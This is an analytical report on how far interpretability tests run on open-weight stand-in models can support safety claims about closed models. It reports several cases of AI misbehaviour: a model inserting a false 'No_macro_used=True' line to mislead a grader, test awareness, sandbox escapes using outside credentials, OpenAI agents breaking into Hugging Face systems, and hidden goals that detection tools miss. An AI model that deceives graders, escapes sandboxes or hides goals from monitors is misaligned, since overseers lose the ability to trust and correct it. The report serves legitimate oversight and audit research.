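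Attention also does little to distinguish good stand-ins from bad ones. The smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model on both predictions and attributions, yet it attended to the same tokens as the larger Qwen models. Attention was similarly misleading about Pythia's name-mover heads in Xu's experiments.

Chlenski and colleagues call their result an "access-validity inversion". The signals that require access to a model's internals agree well between models but predict the effects of deletions poorly, while anyone with access to log-probabilities can measure those effects directly. Their later checks support this for attention but weaken it for another internal signal, the distance ‖Δ*z*‖ that a deletion moves the final vector. This distance accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the size of the effect on another model over all deletions, but 43 percent over deletions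 of passage sentences alone. The first figure was low because deleting the system instructions moves the vector a long way but hardly changes the answer.

An open model's internals can therefore give a reviewer some idea of how much a sentence matters to another model, but they are much less informative about the direction of the effect. The alignment between Δ*z* and *v* had a median *r*² of only 0.201 between open models.

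Chlenski and colleagues also repeated the comparison at every layer of the five open models, on 500 prompts. Agreement in movement along the answer direction was very low in the first 55 percent of the layers (*r*² of 0.08 or less), then rose to about 0.40 at the end. These results are weak evidence about SAEs or NLAs, because a model may represent the relevant information in its middle layers without yet expressing it along the answer direction.

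### What changes when the correct answer is held fixed

Part of the gap between the scores for predictions (0.718) and attributions (0.451) comes from how they are calculated, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that models agree more on answers than on reasons.

BoolQ mixes questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false". Two accurate models will both have high log-odds on the first group and low log-odds on the second. This alone produces a high correlation, even if the models disagree completely about which of the "true" questions are easy. Attributions are differences between two log-odds on the same question, so most of this effect cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores on subsets of the questions:

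| Questions | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs where predictions agree better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

When all the questions have the same correct answer, the gap between the models' agreement on certainty and their agreement on supporting sentences narrows or disappears. Among questions that both models answer correctly, the gap reverses, and the models agree more about which sentences support the answer than about how certain to be.

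The claim that prediction agreement overstates attribution agreement is thus mostly about pooled scores. The attribution score itself is stronger evidence against relying on a stand-in's explanations. It stays between about 0.43 and 0.56 in every row of the table, although it could reach at least 0.91 given the noise. The workshop abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for mechanistic insight to transfer. The current abstract says only that it is insufficient, which fits these results better.

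Pooled prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the models that agreed best on answers generally also agreed best on attributions.

### When Qwen's explanations match GPT-4o's

The averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues found a way to use the open model alone to predict where its explanations are likely to match the closed model. For each BoolQ question, they calculated how far Qwen 2.5 14B's confidence in its own answer fell when they deleted the most important sentence in the passage, a drop they call the model's support. Then they checked whether the same sentence was most important for GPT-4o.

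For the one-third of questions with the highest support, the two models had the same top sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the rest. The *r*² between their attributions for passage sentences was 0.57 for the high-support questions and 0.14 for the rest.

A random choice of sentence would match GPT-4o's on 29 percent of the high-support questions. A simple word-matching rule does better without any model. It chooses whichever sentence has the most content words in common with the question, and its choice matches GPT-4o's on 63 percent. Qwen's 82 percent is 19 percentage points higher than the rule's score.

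The pattern held for other models. Qwen matched the six API models on 76 to 86 percent of its high-support questions and 43 to 53 percent of the rest, and Llama 3.1 8B did nearly as well. Two API models agreed with each other on 78 percent of Qwen's high-support questions, so on those questions Qwen predicted a closed model's answers about as well as another closed model would have.

Qwen's confidence was a poor substitute for support. When Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by confidence, the median match was 57 percent for the most confident third and 61 percent for the others. A model can have high confidence in an answer without relying on any one sentence.

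Two limits matter for safety reviews:

- **Answers that rest on an absence.** Between 82 and 86 percent of the high-support questions were ones that the open model answered "true". One sentence often states such an answer outright, whereas "false" often depends on what the passage leaves out, and no deletion can reveal that. On questions that Qwen answered "false", the match was only 53 to 68 percent even with high support.
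- **The target's mistakes.** When a closed model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the same one, their top sentences matched on 66 to 80 percent of high-support questions. When Qwen was right and the closed model was wrong, they matched on only 40 to 49 percent. A reviewer often wants to explain exactly those failures that the stand-in doesn't share.

### A different intervention and a different score

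Chlenski and colleagues also tested changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. They gave all eleven models ten alternative system prompts on 400 ANLI questions and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The average *r*² was 0.480 for the log-odds but 0.092 for the shifts. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with an *r*² of 0.840 for log-odds, reached only 0.095 for shifts. The log-odds values include the effect of mixing questions with different correct answers, but the values for shifts are still low. If a change in the instructions makes an open model behave differently, the reviewer has little reason to expect the same shift in a closed model and should test the change there.

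In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations from small open models. They mainly wanted to save money, since explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs by a standard method takes about 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. They reported that explanations from cheap models were over 90 percent as faithful as GPT-4o's own, at 9.5 percent of the cost.

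Liu and colleagues used two methods, one of which is LIME. LIME makes 1,000 copies of an input with some words removed, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the remaining words. The researchers scored an explanation by how often its formula predicted GPT-4o's output on altered inputs. On multiple-choice questions, LIME explanations made from GPT-4o itself were right 88.0 percent of the time, while those made from Qwen 2.5 14B were right 82.2 percent, or 93 percent as often.

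This doesn't contradict Chlenski and colleagues, because two formulas can give different weights to the same words and still predict the same answer for most altered inputs. Liu and colleagues also used a stand-in's explanation only for inputs on which both models gave the same answer. Before relying on a stand-in for a task, they compared its explanations with the target's on up to 50 inputs.

The explanations were good enough for practical work. When Liu and colleagues used them to remove harmful examples from prompts in a sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy recovered to 94.0 percent, compared with 94.2 percent using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1 percent after random removal. Someone editing a prompt can test the result on GPT-4o straight away, but a claim about why GPT-4o gave a particular answer depends on the individual attributions being right. Chlenski and colleagues measured those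 attributions.

### Which models and claims the test can cover

The study's three proprietary models date from 2024 and 2025. Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because neither gives users log-probabilities. However, a user on OpenAI's developer forum obtained them from GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off (*GPT-5.1/5.2*), a setting that OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes as the default for GPT-5.2. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. Even when users can get log-probabilities, these cover the model without the reasoning that users may depend on for difficult tasks.

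A reviewer without log-probabilities can still delete sentences and see whether the answer changes. As *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, this gives much rougher explanations, because the reviewer sees an effect only if a deletion changes the most likely answer. In the bridge example, removing the toll sentence would lower the closed model's log-odds from 3.47 to 0.46, but the model would still answer "true", so the reviewer would see no effect.

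The test also works best when a model chooses between a few fixed answers, whereas safety arguments more often concern long conversations or agents that write and run code. Chlenski and colleagues note that open-ended text, which makes up most real use, gives no obvious single number to compare, and that deleting a sentence can leave an unnatural prompt, which has side effects.

Finally, the experiments changed the models' inputs but did not directly change their activations. They show how far two models depend on the same text, but they do not directly check a developer's claim that its model recognises a test without saying so, because that claim is about an internal state. Chlenski and colleagues leave steering vectors, SAE features and direct changes to activations for future work.

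## Which claims about the deployed model stay out of reach?

Tests on open models are least useful for settling three kinds of interpretability claims about a closed model: how often something happens inside it, how it represented its own action on one occasion, and whether something is absent from it. In 2026, Anthropic made all three kinds of claims about Claude.

- **A rate.** In the destructive coding test, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.6, "NLA explanations show signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time". The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that measures coding ability, and under 1 percent in real conversations.
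- **An episode.** Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a training task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. On Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reading of the NLA's output, the model "views its variable assignment as a trick to mislead the grader".
- **An absence.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

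A test on an open stand-in model provides evidence about only the first two of the four links between that test and a developer's safety claim. How much evidence it provides depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Does the method work on the stand-in? | Does it work on the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The test can check whether the measured rate rises and falls when it should | Some evidence about the direction of a change, very little about the size of a rate |
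| Episode | The test can check whether the tool recognises an intention that researchers planted | Some evidence that such readings can be right, none that this one is |
| Absence | The test can measure how often the tool finds a planted goal | Very little, because the tool may miss more on the target |

The other two links are the developer's use of the method and the step from the method's reading to a safety claim. Reviewers can sometimes judge both from what the developer publishes, without running any model.

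### From 16 percent to a true rate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. A second model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing test awareness if the grader flagged even one of the 50.

Suppose that Claude really recognises the test in a share *t* of transcripts. The procedure flags a share *d* of those, its detection rate, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. Then

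measured rate = *t* × *d* + (1 − *t*) × *f*, so *t* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

With a measured rate of 16 percent, *t* varies widely. The detection and false alarm rates in this table are invented:

| | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% detection | 17% | 7.5% |
| 30% detection | 52% | 30% |

A reviewer who plants awareness of tests in Llama can measure *d* and *f* for Llama. To choose Claude's cell in the table, the reviewer has to assume that *d* and *f* are the same for Claude.

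A false alarm rate of 10 percent is plausible. One flagged description is enough to cause a false alarm, so if the grader's errors were independent, it would reach that rate by wrongly flagging one description in 500. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent, but that sample is too small to rule out such an error rate. The low figure for real conversations is better evidence that false alarms are rare, but those conversations don't look like tests, and the false alarms that matter here would occur on test prompts that Claude had not recognised as tests.

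Direct evidence from Claude shows that the procedure also misses cases. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Part of the reason is that the procedure samples only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention awareness of being tested even at tokens right next to the written suspicion.

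Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that the rate is calibrated, and they call the 50-token rule arbitrary. They recommend using the numbers only to compare tests or conditions, and they have good evidence from Claude itself for that use. On six evaluations, steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate, and steering away from it lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the changes could have been due to chance. A reviewer could repeat both experiments on Gemma with the NLA that Anthropic released. Similar results would support using the method to compare conditions, but they would not show whether the 16 percent figure is accurate.

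It is also unclear which descriptions should count as awareness of being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that anyone is testing it now. If many of the flagged descriptions are like this, the 26 percent figure is weaker evidence about whether Claude behaves differently in tests.

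### What the model took its action to be

The macro episode raises a different difficulty, which is that an NLA may infer things the activation does not contain. If an activation contains only the facts that the script uses a macro and that a line denies it, the model that writes the descriptions might add the motive itself, as a human reader would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the method's most worrying possibility. They measured how often NLAs make false claims about the text in front of the model, but could not do the same for claims about the model's reasoning.

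A stand-in test can show whether an NLA tends to make this mistake. For example, a reviewer could give Gemma the same script in two settings, one where Gemma has learned to mislead graders and one where it has copied the false line from a template. If the NLA mentioned deception in both, its reading of Mythos Preview would deserve much less trust. If it mentioned deception only in the first, that reading would become more plausible. But the reviewer still couldn't examine the activations behind the Mythos Preview reading, which came from a training run inside Anthropic.

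The developer can do more than the reviewer with a single episode. In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 in advance and relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, also pointed to the earlier calculation. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The reviewer can assess that reasoning but can't rerun either method.

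Sometimes outsiders can't even reproduce the behaviour being studied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt showed a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's descriptions to describe a penalty for even numbers and converted the edit into a steering vector, which made the model give odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the computation, and it did not seem to occur on the public API.

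In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic went from describing single episodes to making a general claim. It wrote that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". This claim has the difficulties of both a claim about an episode and a claim about a rate. A reader needs to know whether the tools can distinguish awareness of wrongdoing from a mere representation of the topic, and in what share of such actions Anthropic found that awareness.

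### When the tool finds nothing

Anthropic bases its absence claims on more than interpretability. The August risk report supports its claim about unknown misalignment with four arguments, which concern earlier Claude models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment, Anthropic's own investigation of how a model behaves and why. The assessment of Opus 4.6 used activation oracles, SAE features and other interpretability tools. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right even if every interpretability tool failed on Claude.

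A clean result is good evidence that a model has no hidden goal only if the tool would probably have found one. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance of a hidden goal at 10 percent, and the tool never gives a false alarm. If the tool finds 90 percent of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the estimate to 1.1 percent. If it finds 15 percent, the estimate falls only to 8.6 percent.

The lower detection rate is realistic. Anthropic had an AI agent investigate the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the underlying motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one. Repeated attempts would help if each had an independent chance of success, but not if the NLA read a layer where the goal wasn't visible.

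In the same experiment, the researchers had trained the successful NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors. When they trained NLAs two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's individual habits but never the reward models behind them. The Opus 4.6 NLA they evaluated was also at two-thirds depth. For a deployed model with an unknown goal, researchers have no earlier work to help them choose which layer to read.

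A reviewer could measure the detection rate on Llama precisely and still not know the rate on Claude. Detection rates varied widely even among the small, similarly behaved open models that Szablewski and colleagues tested. A false positive gives the developer something to investigate, but a missed goal looks the same as no goal, whether the tool missed it because of the wrong layer, too little training or an unlucky choice of tokens. NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a transcript much longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the developer has to choose which parts to read. Some information, such as the trigger for a backdoor, may exist in a form that no NLA can put into words.

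Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk changed during the year. In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic said it had assessed the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. By September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic attributed its increased uncertainty to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Those incidents were model behavior that people could observe without reading activations.

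### Differences that a reviewer cannot inspect

If a tool missed 20 percent of planted goals in Gemma, outsiders couldn't adjust that figure to estimate the miss rate on Claude, because they don't know enough about most of the differences between the models.

The size and architecture of a closed model are usually secret. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Without these details, a reviewer can't tell whether the deployed model is twice or fifty times as large as the open-weight stand-in, or whether it is a mixture-of-experts model.

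Developers can use training data to confirm what an interpretability method suggests. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Anthropic's researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. An outsider with the same descriptions could have made a plausible guess but would have had no way to check it.

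Post-training shapes what a model refuses and how it responds to tests, and the product around the model also affects which answers users get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and for biology Opus 5 does, as Help Net Security reported. A finding about Fable's activations doesn't cover those answers.

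The developer's tool also differs from the one a reviewer can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the Claude NLAs on about 95 percent ordinary text, with the rest from transcripts of earlier Claude models. For the open-model NLAs, they gave activations from chats half the weight in the reinforcement learning stage. The released tools were therefore trained more on conversations, so a reviewer who tests them on chats might overestimate how well the Claude versions work on the same material. The results also depend on how long the NLA is trained. In the hidden-goal experiment, mentions of reward models jumped about halfway through training and then fell back, and the researchers don't know why.

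Finally, the deployed model keeps changing. The 16 percent figure is for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and Opus 5.5 followed in September. Behaviour can change greatly between versions. In a test where most tasks required the model to break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so the older rate of unspoken suspicion is a poor guide to the current one. Even evaluators with special access may see a different version from the one released. Mowshowitz noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

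### A behaviour in Claude and a direction in Llama

Similar behaviour in a closed model and an open one does not establish that a mechanism found in the open model also explains the closed one. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) studied a behaviour in closed models, looked for its mechanism in open ones, and explicitly acknowledged the gap between the two.

The behavioural part covers 145 runs of Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. The prompt asked each model to make a long series of observations about what happens inside it as it processes the question "What are you?", and then to end on a single word. All three models used terms such as "loop", "shimmer" and "resonance". With a neutral prompt, every final word suggested experience, for example "wondering". When the prompt said the model was just processing, 91 percent of the final words were mechanical.

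Dadfar then found a direction for self-examination in Llama 3.1 by comparing the model's activations for the word "glint" when it described its own processing and when it described light on a lake. Adding this direction to the 70-billion-parameter model made introspective words 20 percent more frequent under a neutral prompt and 29 percent more frequent under a prompt that denied the model any inner life.

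He also tested whether use of the words correlates with anything in the activations. Across 50 runs, Llama used "loop" and related words more often when the size of its activations changed less from one token to the next (a correlation of 0.44). In 25 texts about subjects such as roller coasters, the correlation was only 0.05. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the contrast is less certain than it looks. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the contrasts were larger, but they involved different words, "mirror" and "expand", and a different property of the activations.

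In the limitations section, Dadfar writes that he "cannot directly verify" that the mechanisms in the open models also produce the behaviour of Claude and GPT. The evidence from Qwen is weaker than that from Llama because he did not extract a direction from Qwen or steer it. He argues that similar behaviour across the closed models and similar results in two open ones support a general mechanism.

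That argument supports the broad idea that a model's words about itself can track something internal, but it doesn't establish what Claude's words track. The two open models differ in which words correspond to which property, and steering or measurement worked best at different depths in each. If Claude writes "loop", a reviewer has no basis for deciding whether Llama's pattern applies, Qwen's does, or neither. A reviewer who found a direction for "this is a test" in Llama would likewise have no basis for using it to explain why Claude behaves well in tests.

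### The developer's reply

A developer could answer that the method is public and the networks are similar, so the same code should behave the same way on both. Llama, Gemma and, as far as anyone outside knows, Claude are all trained to predict text and then to act as assistants. NLAs have produced informative descriptions in several Claude models and several open ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions of one model, though they did not study this carefully. Someone who claims the method fails on the deployed model should be able to suggest why.

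Evidence from open-weight models is a good answer to a reviewer who doubts that NLAs work on Claude at all. It is most convincing for a method such as the J-lens, which leaves the developer few choices, and weaker for NLAs, because developers adjust the code when they apply it. They choose the layer, the training text, and a number that sets how strongly to feed each activation into the model that describes it. The quality of the descriptions depends noticeably on that number, which the researchers chose by trying a range of values. They also changed the reward formula after finding that Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces activations far larger than the rest.

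The hidden-goal experiment is the clearest counterexample. The network and the method stayed the same, but moving the NLA from one layer to another determined whether its descriptions mentioned reward models at all. If changing the layer can do that within one model, similarity between two models can't guarantee that a tool will miss as little in one as in the other. The developer's reply therefore makes a vivid, independently checked reading of Claude more likely to be correct, but it adds little support for the 16 percent figure or for a report that the tools found no hidden goal.

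## How can a stand-in test be designed to say more about the deployed model?

A reviewer can make a stand-in test harder to pass by luck and add a check on the closed model that doesn't require its weights. Both help, but only the check gives direct evidence about the model the safety claim covers.

The hypothetical developer described earlier argues that its closed model is safe, partly because an NLA found no hidden goal in it. The reviewer wants to know how likely the NLA was to find a hidden goal if there had been one.

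### A protocol for the open models

1. Write down the developer's claim in its own words, with the version of the model, the layer that the tool read and the amount of text it covered. Keep the result ("the tool found no hidden goal") apart from the conclusion ("the model has no hidden goal"). The conclusion depends on how often the tool misses hidden goals, which the reviewer can measure on open models.
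2. Publish the pass criterion before running the test. In this example, the reviewer will make 20 versions of each stand-in with a hidden goal and 10 control versions without one. To pass on a stand-in, an investigator with the tool must find at least 12 of the 20 goals, find at least 4 more than an investigator without it, and report a goal in at most 1 of the controls.
3. Choose stand-ins from several families, of several sizes and with different post-training, and check that none is built on another, as the DeepSeek model was on Qwen3 8B.
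4. Plant the goals by several training methods, because a tool that finds a behaviour planted one way may miss the same behaviour planted another way. One team should do the planting, and another should run the tool without knowing which versions are controls.
5. Give the investigator without the tool the same transcripts, time and budget.
6. Report the result for every stand-in and every planting method, including the failures.

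The pass criterion has to name the exact measure. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, illustrate this with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The researchers change the symptoms in a description, restore one component's original activations, and see whether the model again labels the case urgent. They measure success by the probability of "urgent". When auditors repeat the analysis using the difference between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several components that had looked important have little effect or the opposite effect. The rest of the study was sound, but the choice of measure invalidates its conclusion. The criterion should also state the expected direction of the effect, which Hong's threshold for emotion steering did not.

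A weak baseline can make a poor tool look useful. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how an auditor's success depends on access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the classifier the auditor trains. In one task, the auditor had 100 to 3,000 queries per model to detect lies told by four open models from different developers, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a first hidden layer was crucial, while more queries and a larger classifier helped modestly. For kinds of lie that the classifier had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help, but a larger classifier still did. A reviewer should therefore include some planted goals unlike those used to tune the tool, and give the investigator without the tool an equal budget for extra queries and computing.

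Running the tool on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, is also a useful check. Lan and colleagues point out that automatic labelling can produce sensible-looking features even in such a model. If the tool reports hidden goals there, its reports about trained models deserve little trust.

### Why the spread matters more than the average

Suppose the reviewer tests the tool on five stand-ins, each with 20 goals, and it finds 18, 16, 15, 12 and 9 of them. The average detection rate is 70 percent, and the tool passes on four of the five stand-ins. Reporting only the best result would give a rate of 90 percent.

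The reviewer mainly wants to know what these results suggest about a sixth model, the closed one. If the six models were random draws from one population, with detection rates roughly in a bell curve, a standard formula would give a range with a 95 percent chance of containing the sixth model's rate:

range = average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of stand-ins, *s* is the standard deviation of their detection rates (17.7 percentage points), and *t* is a constant that depends on *k* (2.78 for five models). The result is 70 ± 54, so the rate for the closed model could be anything from 16 to 100 percent. With 20 stand-ins and the same spread, the range would still start at 32 percent. A reviewer may therefore learn more by finding out why the tool did badly on the fifth model than by adding 15 more stand-ins.

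Even this range is probably too narrow, because a frontier model isn't a random draw from the models a university can download and run.

Goyal and colleagues report the best score among the classifier designs they tried at each level of resources. That suits their question of what an auditor could achieve. But a reviewer judging a tool that a developer has already used needs the results for every reasonable setting, since the developer may not have found the best one.

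Planting more goals also puts a tighter limit on the tool's miss rate. If a tool finds all 20 goals in one stand-in, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because a tool with that miss rate would find all 20 about one time in twenty. To lower this limit to 5 percent, the reviewer would need about 60 planted goals, and the tool would have to find all of them.

### Using a trend across sizes

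Testing several sizes from one family can show whether a tool gets better or worse as models grow. Suppose that it finds 80 of 100 planted goals in a model with 1 billion parameters, 70 of 100 at 10 billion and 57 of 100 at 100 billion. A straight line fits the log-odds of detection well:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.39 − 0.55 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

Here *p* is the detection rate. If the line continues, the tool will find 43 percent of hidden goals in a model with 1 trillion parameters and 31 percent at 10 trillion. Sampling error alone gives these predictions wide 95 percent ranges, 29 to 59 percent and 15 to 53 percent. The direction of the trend is more informative, because a falling detection rate is a reason for doubt when the tool finds no hidden goals in a larger model. If the rate were flat, size would be a less likely cause of failure.

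To apply the trend line to a closed model, the reviewer has to assume that the trend continues beyond the largest model tested and that a model with different training data and post-training falls on the same line. The reviewer also needs to know the closed model's size.

Meta's Muse Spark shows how awkward that last requirement can be. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta disclosed neither its parameter count nor its architecture at launch. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* reported that an open version had 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. On the invented line, the predicted detection rate is 45 percent if the total count matters and 62 percent if the active count does.

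A reviewer who doesn't know the deployed model's exact size can instead calculate the size at which the line crosses 50 percent, which is about 330 billion parameters. The reviewer could then ask the developer only whether its model is larger than that. The answer would reveal much less than the exact size.

### Stand-ins from the same developer

An open model may share some data, code and training methods with a closed model from the same developer. The overlap varies, and companies disclose little about it.

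Of the open-weight stand-ins, Muse Spark Open is the most closely related to a deployed closed model. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), it is version 1.2 of the line that Meta launched as a closed product. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* reported that the open version received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails, so a finding about how it refuses requests may not hold for the version that Meta serves. Meta also keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Muse Spark Open is an obvious stand-in for that model, but outsiders would need to know how Meta built Muse Wonder to judge how good a stand-in it is.

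Muse Glimmer is a more distant relative of Muse, distilled from it to 30 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face (2026). Distillation should make the two models behave alike, but the findings of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that an interpretability tool may still give different results on them.

Google describes Gemma as built from the same research and technology as its closed Gemini models. OpenAI has described the post-training of gpt-oss as similar to that of o4-mini, an older closed model. Neither description is specific enough to show whether a safety-relevant feature of the open model also exists in the company's current closed models. The sentences that mattered to an answer matched only slightly better between models from the same family than between models from different families, so the reviewer should measure how similar the two models are rather than assume they are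 similar because the same company made both.

Anthropic offers no such stand-in. Masnick wrote in July 2026 that the company had so far refused to release any open-weight models (*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*), and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also describes Claude as closed. Even the NLAs that Anthropic offers for download are built from other companies' models. Reviewers of Claude therefore have to use other companies' models as stand-ins, which makes evidence from Claude itself more important.

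### Checking predictions through the API

Many claims about a model's internals imply something about its behaviour. If a developer reports that its model recognised a test because the prompt contained fake company names, replacing them with more realistic names should change what the model does. A reviewer can write down such predictions, then run the original and altered versions of each prompt many times on one dated version of the closed model.

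A successful prediction is strong evidence for the developer's reading only if it would probably have failed had the reading been wrong. Suppose a prediction has an 80 percent chance of success if the reading is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong, because anyone could guess it from the transcript. Success then multiplies the odds that the reading is right by only about 1.3. If the chances are 50 and 10 percent, success multiplies those odds by five. To find predictions that are stronger evidence, the reviewer can ask a colleague who has seen only the transcripts to make predictions too, then set aside any that the colleague also makes.

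This works for a claim about what influenced the model's behaviour, but it is much less useful for the claim that a model has no hidden goal, because a well-hidden goal may not affect any answer the reviewer thinks to request.

### Tests that the developer runs

An outsider can use a prompt to put known content into a closed model, even though they can't plant a goal in it. Anthropic's researchers used such a prompt when they told Claude to think about citrus fruits. A reviewer could choose 50 concepts, write a similar prompt for each, and have the developer run its own tool on the deployed model as it processes them. The developer would return the tool's descriptions in random order, and the reviewer would try to match them to the prompts. Success would show that the tool can read at least some content in the deployed model. A concept the model was told to think about is probably much easier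 to find than a goal it conceals, so the score wouldn't measure how often the tool detects hidden goals.

In a more demanding test, the reviewer would choose goals, and the developer would train them into some copies of the deployed model without telling its interpretability team which ones. Anthropic has run a similar exercise on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it chose the hidden objective itself.

In either case, the reviewer needs to know that the developer tested the right model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. A matching hash would prevent a developer from quietly substituting a cleaner version. The developer would also have to show that the servers running its product use the same file.

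### Supervised access to activations

Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any process on a model without being able to copy its parameters. They and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describe several safeguards:

| Safeguard | How it protects the model | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface | Allows only certain types of query | The reviewer can't run arbitrary code |
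| Secure enclave | Hardware shields the computation from whoever operates the machine | In 2025, nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of parameters |
| Homomorphic encryption | The evaluator computes on data that stay encrypted | Far from ready for modern language models |
| Clean room | Reviewers study confidential material in an isolated environment | Reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it |

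Tlaie and Farrell preferred visits to the developer's premises, but in 2025 they thought legal and geopolitical obstacles made it unfeasible to require them generally. They recommended voluntary visits in the meantime, and the embedded teams of autumn 2026 are a version of these visits.

Results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that a reviewer might need activations from only one layer for a task like lie detection. The reviewer could also ask for summary figures, such as an NLA's rebuild score, which would not reveal the activations themselves.

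The terms of access can matter as much as the type. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

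### Where a stand-in test fits in an outside review

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build frontier models, calls a check of a developer's own evaluation a confirmatory assessment. It lists three kinds:

- Replication testing repeats some or all of the developer's evaluation.
- Methodology review examines whether the evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure.
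- Holistic review follows the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion.

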